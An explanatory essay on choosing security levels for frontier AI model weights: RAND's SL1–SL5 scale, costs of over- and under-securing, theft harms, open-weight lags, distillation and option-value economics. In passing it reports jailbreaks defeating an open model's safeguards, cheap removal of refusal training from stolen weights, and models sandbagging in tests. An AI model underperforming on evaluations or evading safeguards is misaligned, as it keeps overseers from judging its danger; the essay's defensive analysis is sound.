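# The unequal costs of too much and too little security for frontier AI model weights

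## Choosing a security level before the danger is known

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models to make predictions about enormous amounts of text, images or other data. When the predictions miss, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers therefore guard the weights of their best models, but must choose how strongly before they know how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands. If protection is weak, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may take a copy that nobody can get back. Strong protection requires money, time and staff, and the model may turn out to be harmless.

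### What the weights are and why a copy is enough

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected processing nodes. Each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which fill terabytes of storage.

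The weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of everything that went into training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model would take the chips, the data and the engineering tricks. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout the weights fit into, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is a far smaller secret than the weights and harder to keep, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

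A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original because both are the same list of numbers. For some purposes it is more useful to a thief than a paid account. A paying customer reaches the model through the developer's servers, where filters and monitoring limit misuse. A thief avoids these controls and can train the model a little further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues compare stolen weights to those of an open-weight model, which the developer publishes for anyone to download. The risks are similar, except that closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or licence to protect. However, a thief doesn't get the developer's later updates or the software that surrounds the model in a finished product.

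Weights are also easier to guard than most of what a developer knows. They are bulky, and most people who use a model never need to read the full file. According to a later RAND report on algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training work better, a developer can gather weights on secured servers but cannot do this with insights, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. So a company could protect its weights very well and still lose the knowledge a rival needs to train a similar model.

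### What a developer knows, and when

Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. In the first and longest stage of training, which takes weeks or months, a language model learns to predict the next word, which only partly matches the developers' aim of an accurate and helpful product. Further training then changes what the model can do. So do the software around it, which may give it a web browser or a memory, and extra computing power at the moment of use. Added software and computing power do not alter the weights, so the same weights can prove more capable a year after their first test than they appeared at the time.

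Testing reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and behaviour in the world, which can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. Models often do better on benchmarks than in practical work, sometimes because a multiple-choice format lets them reach the right answer by a shortcut. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities, some of which are hard to check without asking the model to do something dangerous, such as a step in making a weapon. In experiments, models have underperformed during tests compared with other settings, which researchers call sandbagging, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

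A developer may thus finish its tests without knowing whether its model is dangerous. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although the companies had not shown that the models were dangerous.

The same problem arises earlier for weight security, because a thief can take the weights during training, before most tests have begun. Stronger protections also take a long time to build, and RAND warned that some of the work needed for its highest security level may take years. A developer that waits for a test result before starting that work may learn that its model is dangerous long before it can protect the weights adequately. RAND mentioned in passing that developers might instead apply strong measures by default to potentially risky models that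 nobody has yet assessed. Here, the default level is the level of security a developer applies while a model's danger is still unknown.

### The five security levels

People in the field mostly rate security on the scale from RAND's 2024 study. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to an armed break-in. They then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against one of those classes.

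| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making untargeted mass attempts |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic, moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
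| SL4 | The leading cyber institutions, in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which such a state gives precedence |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but wrote only that one could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5, the highest level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, keeps the word "plausibly".

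Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the measures get more intrusive at higher levels. At SL3, staff can work with the weights only through a software interface that makes copying them difficult. The developer also maintains two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose everything. SL5 requires eight such layers. Outside production use, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, and everyone who enters is supervised. If a critical fault halts the product, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the cause.

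RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force of about 40 people from across the industry, said the group aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. The talk left open whether a company could still serve a model to users at that level. In December 2026 the leading US developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were reportedly at or just below SL3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

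The scale sorts protections by the kind of thief they should keep out. RAND was explicit that the scale does not settle which level a model needs. That depends on what the model can do, which the developer does not yet know.

### Two ways of being wrong

In the simplest case, a developer chooses either strong or weak security, and the model later turns out to be either dangerous or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes.

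| | The model turns out dangerous | The model turns out harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong security** | The protection fits the need. Theft is less likely, though still possible. | Over-securing: the developer has paid for protection that the model did not need. |
| **Weak security** | Under-securing: a capable thief may get a dangerous model, for good. | The protection fits the need. The developer has saved the cost, though a theft would still lose it a valuable product. |

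Over-securing means protecting a model's weights more strongly than its capabilities turn out to require, and under-securing means protecting them less strongly than required. Both are judged in hindsight. A developer may choose SL4 for excellent reasons and learn a year later that SL2 would have been enough. It has then over-secured, even though its decision was reasonable at the time.

Real cases are less tidy, since danger comes in degrees and there are five security levels rather than two. SL3 could be too much for one model and far too little for the next. Still, as the table shows, a developer that over-secures always spends more on salaries and equipment and works more slowly, while one that under-secures suffers a loss only if someone steals the weights, and it may go years without any loss. Under-securing can therefore look more economical than over-securing from the first month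 and for a long time afterwards.

Governments face a similar choice about AI as a whole, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. In their account, either mistake can be hard to undo, whereas the usual argument about model weights is that only too little security is hard to undo.

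### The asymmetry claim and its premises

The argument for starting with strong security is that a developer can later relax security that proves unnecessary, but cannot undo the theft of a model. The developer should therefore loosen security only when the evidence allows.

The claim that a leaked copy cannot be recalled is hard to dispute. When weights are public, Bengio and colleagues note, hosting sites can take them down, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. A thief who keeps the file private is even harder to reach. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. But the conclusion about defaults also rests on four other premises, each of which could be false even if the copy is permanent.

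The loss from a theft of model weights may not last as long as the stolen copy. A thief can keep the file forever, but the advantage it gives depends on what everybody else has, and a model that leads the field today may be ordinary in a few years. Much of the loss may have faded by then if the thief has done nothing irreparable. But if the thief has used the model to build a weapon, or to train a better model sooner, the loss may outlast any interest in the weights.

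The argument also assumes that the costs of security do not last. Some, such as the wages of extra guards, end when the security does, but others may not. A developer that has lost six months to slow procedures cannot get them back by abolishing the procedures, and an engineer who has left for a competitor may not return, so a company that falls behind in these ways could stay behind. Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information typical of secret US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies, and that very few frontier engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert.

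The developer must also be able to relax its security later, and must actually do it. A rule that two people have to approve each use of the weights is easy to drop, but special hardware and a purpose-built data centre are harder to undo. The argument for starting with high security tends to overlook how hard it is to relax security safely. Somebody has to conclude that the model is harmless, and the evidence for that comes from the same kind of tests whose unreliability was the reason for starting high. If those tests are too weak to justify low security at the beginning, they may still be too weak six months later. Better tests or long experience with the model might provide the missing evidence, but otherwise the high-security default could become permanent.

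Finally, strong security has to make theft less likely. The experts whom RAND consulted largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would already suffice against every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either of these views is right, moving from SL3 to SL5 reduces the risk very little, because either little risk remains at SL3 or the developer cannot do much about it. Strong security is therefore worthwhile only if the truth lies somewhere between them.

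Protection has to be complete, because a thief needs only one way in. RAND gives the example of a developer whose security is comprehensive except that it keeps additional, less secure copies of the weights. Spending more on software defences does not make up for staff an attacker can bribe.

The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. If the loss from theft is large enough, strong security could be the right default even though some of its costs are permanent. How large the loss must be depends partly on the rule used to compare an uncertain disaster with a certain expense. But if strong security fails to stop thieves, the argument fails however large the potential loss, because the developer would bear both the costs of over-securing and the losses of under-securing.

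## What a weight theft costs and how long the loss lasts

A developer whose weights are stolen still has its model and can keep selling it, but it no longer controls who else runs the model or what they do with it. The thief can keep the copy forever, though some of the harm may end within months. How bad it is to under-secure weights therefore depends on how much harm the thief does that would not have happened anyway, and for how long.

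### From the copy to the harm

The developer cannot recall stolen weights or apply its filters and monitoring to them. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI was writing about open-weight models, but a thief can do the same to stolen weights.

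Open-weight models also give an idea of what it would cost to remove a stolen model's safeguards. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, or Z.ai. An attacker may not need to spend that much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards in place, but someone who stole Claude's weights would escape at least the safeguards that run on Anthropic's servers.

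The developer also loses the ability to correct its mistakes. If a model on its servers proves more dangerous than it appeared in testing, the developer can tighten the filters, limit access to trusted customers or withdraw the model. The developer cannot do any of this to a stolen copy, or see what the thief is using it for.

The thief may then pass the weights on. An intelligence service has good reason not to, since its advantage depends on others not having the model. But a criminal group may sell copies, and a disgruntled employee may post the file publicly. Posting it has the same effect as an open-weight release, which AISI says creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" for dangerous models.

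### Three losses and who bears them

The developer loses commercial value. A competitor with the weights can offer the same service without paying for the training, although it may struggle to sell a recognisably stolen model where the developer can sue. This loss shrinks quickly because rivals soon release models that do similar work for less. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) judged that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on tasks that both models solved every time.

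A theft also shortens the capability lead, the time by which a developer or country is ahead of those who would gain from the theft. A foreign laboratory that steals a model immediately gains that model's capabilities. The file does not contain the training methods, so the laboratory doesn't learn how to build the next model, but it can use the stolen one in its own research.

The remaining loss is misuse by people who could never have built the model, such as extortionists who break into hospital computers or a group that wants to make a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools to help with cyberattacks. Most victims have no connection with the developer, so a developer that counts only its own lost revenue will protect its weights less than the public would want, even if it judges every probability correctly.

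The three losses also end at different times. The commercial loss ends when competitors sell something equally good at a similar price. The loss of a lead over China ends, if it ends at all, when Chinese laboratories would have matched the stolen model on their own. The theft stops adding to criminal misuse only when someone publishes equally capable weights, because criminals cannot run a rival company's closed model without its safeguards.

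### How irreversible the loss is

The loss of control over the stolen copy is irreversible, meaning that no later spending or change of mind can undo it, but much of the harm may be reversible.

The cost of a theft is the extra harm it causes. This is the harm the thief does with the stolen model, minus the harm the same thief would have done with the best model available without stealing. Adding up the extra harm year by year, until others have the same capability, gives a simple formula:

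Loss = h × T + D

Here h is the average extra harm per year, T is the number of years until the thief could have had an equally capable model anyway, and D is any damage that lasts beyond that point.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that extra cybercrime initially costs $4 billion a year and falls evenly to zero as others catch up, so that h is $2 billion. If catching up takes six months, the loss is $1 billion. If it takes three years, the loss is $6 billion, although the copy is permanent in both cases. Suppose also that the thief, or someone who buys the weights from the thief, has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion.

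| | Six-month lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cybercrime | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Chance that the theft causes a pandemic | 0.25% | about 1.5% |
| Cost of the pandemic if it happens | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Cost of the pandemic multiplied by its chance | $25 billion | about $150 billion |

A shorter lead reduces the chance of the pandemic but not the harm it would do, because the deaths would be permanent even if open-weight models caught up a month later. Even with the six-month lead, the pandemic accounts for 25 times as much of the loss as cybercrime. That ratio depends heavily on the assumed chance of the pandemic. If that chance were a hundred times smaller, cybercrime would account for most of the loss.

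The loss of a strategic lead may not fade either. A laboratory seven months behind could steal the leading model and use it to speed up its own research. Seven months later, when it would have had a model of that quality anyway, it would have a better one, and the original lead would not return. The leading country would also lose the chance to use its lead as planned, for example to repair vulnerable software or negotiate from a strong position.

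Where the extra harm does fade, it is often because other people can now do the same things without the stolen model. A model that could write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on the day of the theft can still do so three years later, unless somebody has fixed the flaw. So T is how long the theft makes the world more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, and the danger itself may last longer.

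### How far behind the others are

Researchers can estimate T by matching a trailing model with a leading model of about the same ability and counting the months between their releases. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap in its collection *Open-weight models*, mostly using an index that combines many benchmarks, and has also compared US and Chinese models released since 2023. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, including one for a 32-step attack on a company that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

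| Trailing models | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight), June 2026 | General | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight), June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight), 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight), October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
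| Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a similar estimate in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). This gap overlaps with the open-weight gap, since the open-weight models in the table that come closest to the frontier are Chinese. All these estimates are much closer to the six-month case than to the three-year one.

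It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been for most of 2025. But Epoch AI measured a slight widening in general ability, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Published benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of the followers' models, because a developer can tune its model to tests it has already seen.

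A thief who gained only four months in early 2026 would have gained a lot of ability. The four-month lag corresponded to eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. Eight points would take nearly seven months at that pace, so the frontier seems to have moved faster than usual in early 2026.

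The best test of a short lead so far concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3 nearly as good at building exploits. Vonk reports that in 410 attempts to exploit known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. On 100 harder tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while two slightly older models had scored zero. One researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of his or her attention, and it found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

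Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have been roughly five months ahead of people who waited for an open-weight model, or six to seven months by Epoch AI's measure.

Defenders benefited from those months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Someone who stole the weights in April would have had the same tool while most of those flaws were still unfixed. The extra harm from hacking is therefore probably greatest soon after a theft, before defenders have used their head start, and a theft can do serious harm even when the lead is only five months.

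For some thefts, T will be longer than the table suggests. The lags are measured between releases, but a thief may steal a model during training, months before its release. They also cover only general ability and hacking, and AISI warns against generalizing from its tests to other capabilities. A model that could help make a pathogen might keep its lead for years if the publishers of open-weight models removed such knowledge from theirs.

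### What limits a thief

A thief still needs computing power, but for many crimes it costs little. At Z.ai's advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so a thousand attempts would cost about $46,000. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A thief without access to a data centre may have to wait for a smaller model of similar ability, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Computing power is a more serious limit for a government that wants thousands of copies doing research around the clock.

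Missing know-how may hold criminals back more than missing hardware. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security specialist named Baker said that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware researchers had found were not very good, and that attackers' skill at using AI had not caught up with their desire to use it. The record of GLM-5.3 fits this. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. But a month is a short time to prepare an attack, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used.

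The third limit is that a stolen model soon becomes outdated, though this matters more to some thieves than others. The model receives no updates, so a company that wants to use it to compete has only months. A laboratory with its own researchers can train the model further, and a criminal breaking into an old, unpatched system doesn't need the latest model.

The public record of confirmed weight thefts is little help in estimating the yearly harm. As of 2024, RAND had counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, and outsiders know of both because the weights appeared in public. Neither resembles the theft SL5 is meant to prevent, in which a foreign intelligence service copies a leading model and keeps the theft secret. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, partly to improve weight security, though there had been no incident or credible concern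 that one had occurred.

Companies also lack good ways to tell each other about thefts. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields which improvements in AI security mattered most. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and trusted systems for sharing incident reports second. The small number of publicly known thefts is therefore weak evidence that thefts are rare, and others may have gone unnoticed.

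### Distillation as another way to take a capability

A rival can also acquire much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, through a method called distillation. The rival sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers are most useful when they include the stronger model's reasoning, since the new model can then learn the intermediate steps too. Companies commonly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but most leading US developers forbid customers to build competing models this way.

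In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly warned about distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers and proxy services to get around US developers' regional restrictions, and spread their requests over many routes to avoid detection. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and makes building a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

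How closely a distilled model matches the original is disputed. An April 2026 White House memorandum stated that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months before but no longer always was, citing the hacking ability of the earlier GLM-5.1. If distillation gives a rival nearly everything that theft would, stealing the weights does little extra harm, and preventing the theft has little benefit.

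But distillation works only on a model the rival can query. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use, or offers it only to a few trusted partners, gives outsiders little or nothing to train on, so a rival would have to steal the weights. Preventing distillation also makes weights more valuable to steal. If US developers block the resellers and the Chinese laboratories fall further behind as a result, T grows, and a theft that would have gained a rival six months might gain it a year or more.

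## Why irreversibility can favour caution

The permanence of a theft makes the loss last longer. An action that people cannot undo also takes away the chance to use what they expect to learn later. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out the size of this additional loss, mostly with examples about land.

### Forests, motorways and better information

Two papers introduced the idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The authority could keep the forest and still build the road ten years later, but once it built the road, it could not bring the forest back.

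Analysts at the time usually replaced the uncertain future value of the forest with its average and compared that with the value of the road. Henry proved that an authority using this method chooses the irreversible option too often, even if it does not mind risk. Fisher (1997) later admitted in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* to having used the method too.

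The mistake is easiest to see when the road looks better on average, but there is a small chance that researchers will find a valuable medicinal plant in the forest. An authority that waits can keep the forest if they find one and build the road if they don't. By relying on the average, the analyst assumes that the authority will want the road in ten years whatever the researchers find, so building it now seems to lose nothing in the later period.

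Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of the flexible action its quasi-option value. Michael Hanemann analysed it further in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), and the definition comes down to a difference between two differences:

Quasi-option value = (advantage of the flexible action when learning is expected) − (advantage of the flexible action when no learning is expected)

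The advantage of starting with the flexible action is its expected value minus that of starting with the irreversible one, assuming the decision-maker makes the best available choice in the second period either way. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the result as a kind of tax on development. An analyst who ignores future learning would have to impose this tax to reach the right decision.

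The formula is simpler when the first action leaves no later choice. Once the road has replaced the forest, news about medicinal plants is useless, so learning adds nothing to the value of building early. The quasi-option value is then what the authority gains from learning if it has kept the forest. This gain is never negative, since the authority can always ignore the news.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, calculated the value of waiting in a partly hypothetical case. A wild relative of corn grows in a remote mountain area of Mexico, and breeders might use it to create corn that grows back every year. They assumed that preserving the area had a 25% chance of bringing any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and that developing it had a 90% chance, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Even so, the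 option value of waiting was $0.328 billion, so immediate development was justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

The flexible action can be the worse choice even when its quasi-option value is positive. The 1985 paper was a reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the total advantage of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had written that an irreversible action may still be right. In their view, irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way".

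### The same calculation for model weights

Strong security is the more flexible choice for a developer, provided it can be relaxed later, because weak security risks a theft that the developer can never undo.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer plans for two periods, and its model is dangerous with probability 0.1. The theft of a dangerous model costs 1,000, while the theft of a harmless one costs nothing. Weak security is free, but thieves succeed against it with probability 0.3 in each period. Strong security stops every theft and costs 28 per period. The developer does not notice thefts, and stealing the same model twice does no extra harm.

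Suppose first that the developer learns nothing between the periods. With weak security throughout, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. The expected loss is therefore 0.1 × 0.51 × 1,000 = 51. Strong security throughout costs 56, and switching halfway costs 58 in either direction, so weak security throughout is the cheapest option by 5.

Now suppose that the developer learns after the first period whether the model is dangerous, and sets security to match. It pays for strong security in the second period only if the model is dangerous, which costs 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 on average, whichever level it started with. In the first period, strong security costs 28, while weak security brings an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30. Starting with strong security therefore has the lower expected total cost, at 30.8 compared with 32.8 for starting with weak security.

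| | Start strong | Start weak | Cheaper start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer learns nothing | 56 | 51 | Weak, by 5 |
| The developer learns the danger after period one and adjusts | 30.8 | 32.8 | Strong, by 2 |

The advantage of starting strong is 2 with learning and −5 without it, so the quasi-option value is 2 − (−5) = 7.

The shorter formula would give the wrong answer here, because weak security does not always lead to a theft, and a developer that starts with weak security can still use what it learns. Learning saves that developer 18.2 (from 51 to 32.8), compared with 25.2 for a developer that starts with strong security (from 56 to 30.8), so the difference is again 7. The developer that starts weak gains less because a thief may already have the model by the time the developer learns anything.

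All of this value comes from the theft being permanent. If the harm ended with each period, a thief would have to steal the model again to do the same damage in the next. Starting with strong security would then cost 2 less whether or not the developer learned anything, so the quasi-option value would be zero.

However, with the other numbers fixed, learning changes the right decision only in the narrow range where a theft costs between about 930 and 1,100. Above that range the developer should start strong, and below it the developer should start weak, whether or not it will learn more. Quasi-option value can change the decision only when the two options have similar expected costs. At a theft cost of 500, for example, the quasi-option value is still 4.5, but starting weak is cheaper by 13.

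### What the result depends on

Starting with strong security is cheaper if the developer has more than a 5/7 chance, or about 71%, of learning the truth after the first period. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. This condition is hard for AI developers to meet. In 2025, several could not tell from their tests whether their new models were dangerous. When a theft goes unnoticed, developers also miss the evidence it could give them about what a stolen model can do.

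The advantage of starting strong also depends on the developer relaxing security if the model proves harmless. If strong security stays in place, starting strong costs 56, just as if the developer had learned nothing. In the example, an 8% chance of failing to relax security is enough to make the weak start cheaper, because starting strong saves only 2 while each unnecessary period of strong security costs 28.

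Bad news, too, is useful only if the developer can act on it, so delays in strengthening security count against starting weak. Suppose a developer starts with weak security, learns that its model is dangerous and cannot strengthen its security before the second period ends. Its expected loss is 51, the same as without the news and 20.2 higher than with a strong start. RAND's warning that parts of SL5 may take years to build therefore strengthens the case for starting early, as long as the developer can later stop paying for what it has built.

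The calculation also assumes that the developer learns equally fast under either level of security. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this independent learning. Botanists can study wild plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to learn how much oil is there. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the case for some development is stronger when only development provides the information.

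Most of what developers learn about a model doesn't depend on how well its weights are secured. Staff can test for dangerous abilities behind strong security, and leaving the weights exposed would teach them nothing more about the model's abilities in biology or hacking. But developers also learn from watching customers use a model, and it is unclear whether a company could serve customers at SL5. Strict security procedures may also slow testing. In the example, starting with weak security would have the lower expected loss if it guaranteed timely information about the model and starting with strong security offered less than a 92% chance of getting it.

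Better tests are valuable whichever level a developer chooses. The best plan costs 51 without learning and 30.8 with it, so the developer should be willing to pay up to 20.2 for a test that reliably reveals the danger after the first period. A more expensive test is not worth buying, even though it would make the strong start more attractive.

### When the security spending is irreversible too

So far, the developer has been able to stop paying for strong security after one period. Suppose instead that it must commit to the full 56 at the start, perhaps because it has to build a special data centre that nobody else would buy. Starting with strong security then costs 56 whatever the developer learns. Starting with weak security still costs 32.8, if the developer can buy one period of strong security later for 28. The weak start is therefore cheaper by 23.2, although the theft is as permanent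 as before.

The same theory applies to sunk costs, meaning money that cannot be recovered once spent. In a 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck describe a firm that can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Because the firm cannot recover the cost of the factory, it may do better to wait even if the factory would be profitable on average, since waiting lets it avoid building when the price falls. Fisher showed that the value of the option to wait has the same mathematical form as the value of keeping the forest. A developer deciding whether to build an expensive data centre faces both kinds of irreversible loss, because it risks losing the weights if it waits and wasting the money if it builds.

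Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out more generally how a person's first choice should change if they expect better information before making a second. In Epstein's model, the person learns the truth only after both choices.

Epstein proved that the effect of more informative news on the best first choice depends on the benefit of making that choice slightly larger, for example by leaving one more field unpaved. This benefit depends on what the person will believe after the news. If its graph curves upwards as those beliefs change (convex), more informative news calls for a larger first choice, and if the graph curves downwards (concave), a smaller one. If it does neither, the effect can go either way. This is because more informative news pushes beliefs closer to certainty in one direction or the other, which raises the average of a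 convex function and lowers the average of a concave one.

Epstein found that better information always discourages an irreversible act when the first choice is all or nothing, such as whether to clear a forest. The same holds for a planner who can choose how much farmland to pave. A field left unpaved is useful if the planner later wants more farmland, and otherwise the planner can still pave it. So the more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave now.

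But Epstein's next example favours less early spending. A producer can order machines now, or wait to learn more about the market and pay a higher price. The more the producer expects to learn, the fewer machines it should order now. For weight security, the farmland result supports protecting the model early, while the machine result supports delaying purchases of equipment the developer may not need.

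Two further cases have no general answer. People who expect to learn more about investment returns might save more now, so they can use what they learn, or save less, because they have less to fear from the future. The better choice depends on how strongly they dislike risk. A firm that must order machines before hiring workers should order more or fewer depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines.

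Climate economists then studied decisions in which acting and waiting can both have irreversible effects. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and money spent on equipment to reduce them cannot be recovered. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed this tension theoretically. The prospect of learning more can justify emitting less today, to avoid permanent damage, or investing less in pollution control, to avoid waste. Kolstad also separated these effects from risk aversion, since a decision-maker can have reason to stay flexible without disliking risk.

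*Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (Kolstad, 1996) used a numerical model of the world economy and found that the build-up of greenhouse gases had no significant effect of this kind, while sunk spending on emissions control had a small one. It also suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. A developer could apply the same idea by starting with protections that are easy to drop, such as two-person approval, before paying for a building.

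Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot be used to determine whether learning calls for more caution. They derived another condition under which it does. They also added learning to an existing numerical model and found that, for most of the values they tried, society should cut emissions less now if it expects better information than if it does not. Some economists had used the irreversibility argument to support the opposite conclusion.

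These climate results do not transfer directly to model weights. Kolstad, like Ulph and Ulph, represented irreversibility by assuming that emissions can never fall below zero. If the news about warming is bad, society can make up for high emissions today by emitting less later, so the assumption matters only if society would then want to remove gas from the air. A developer has no similar way to make up for a theft. In this respect a theft is more like losing a forest than emitting an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and the case for early caution is stronger than in the climate models.

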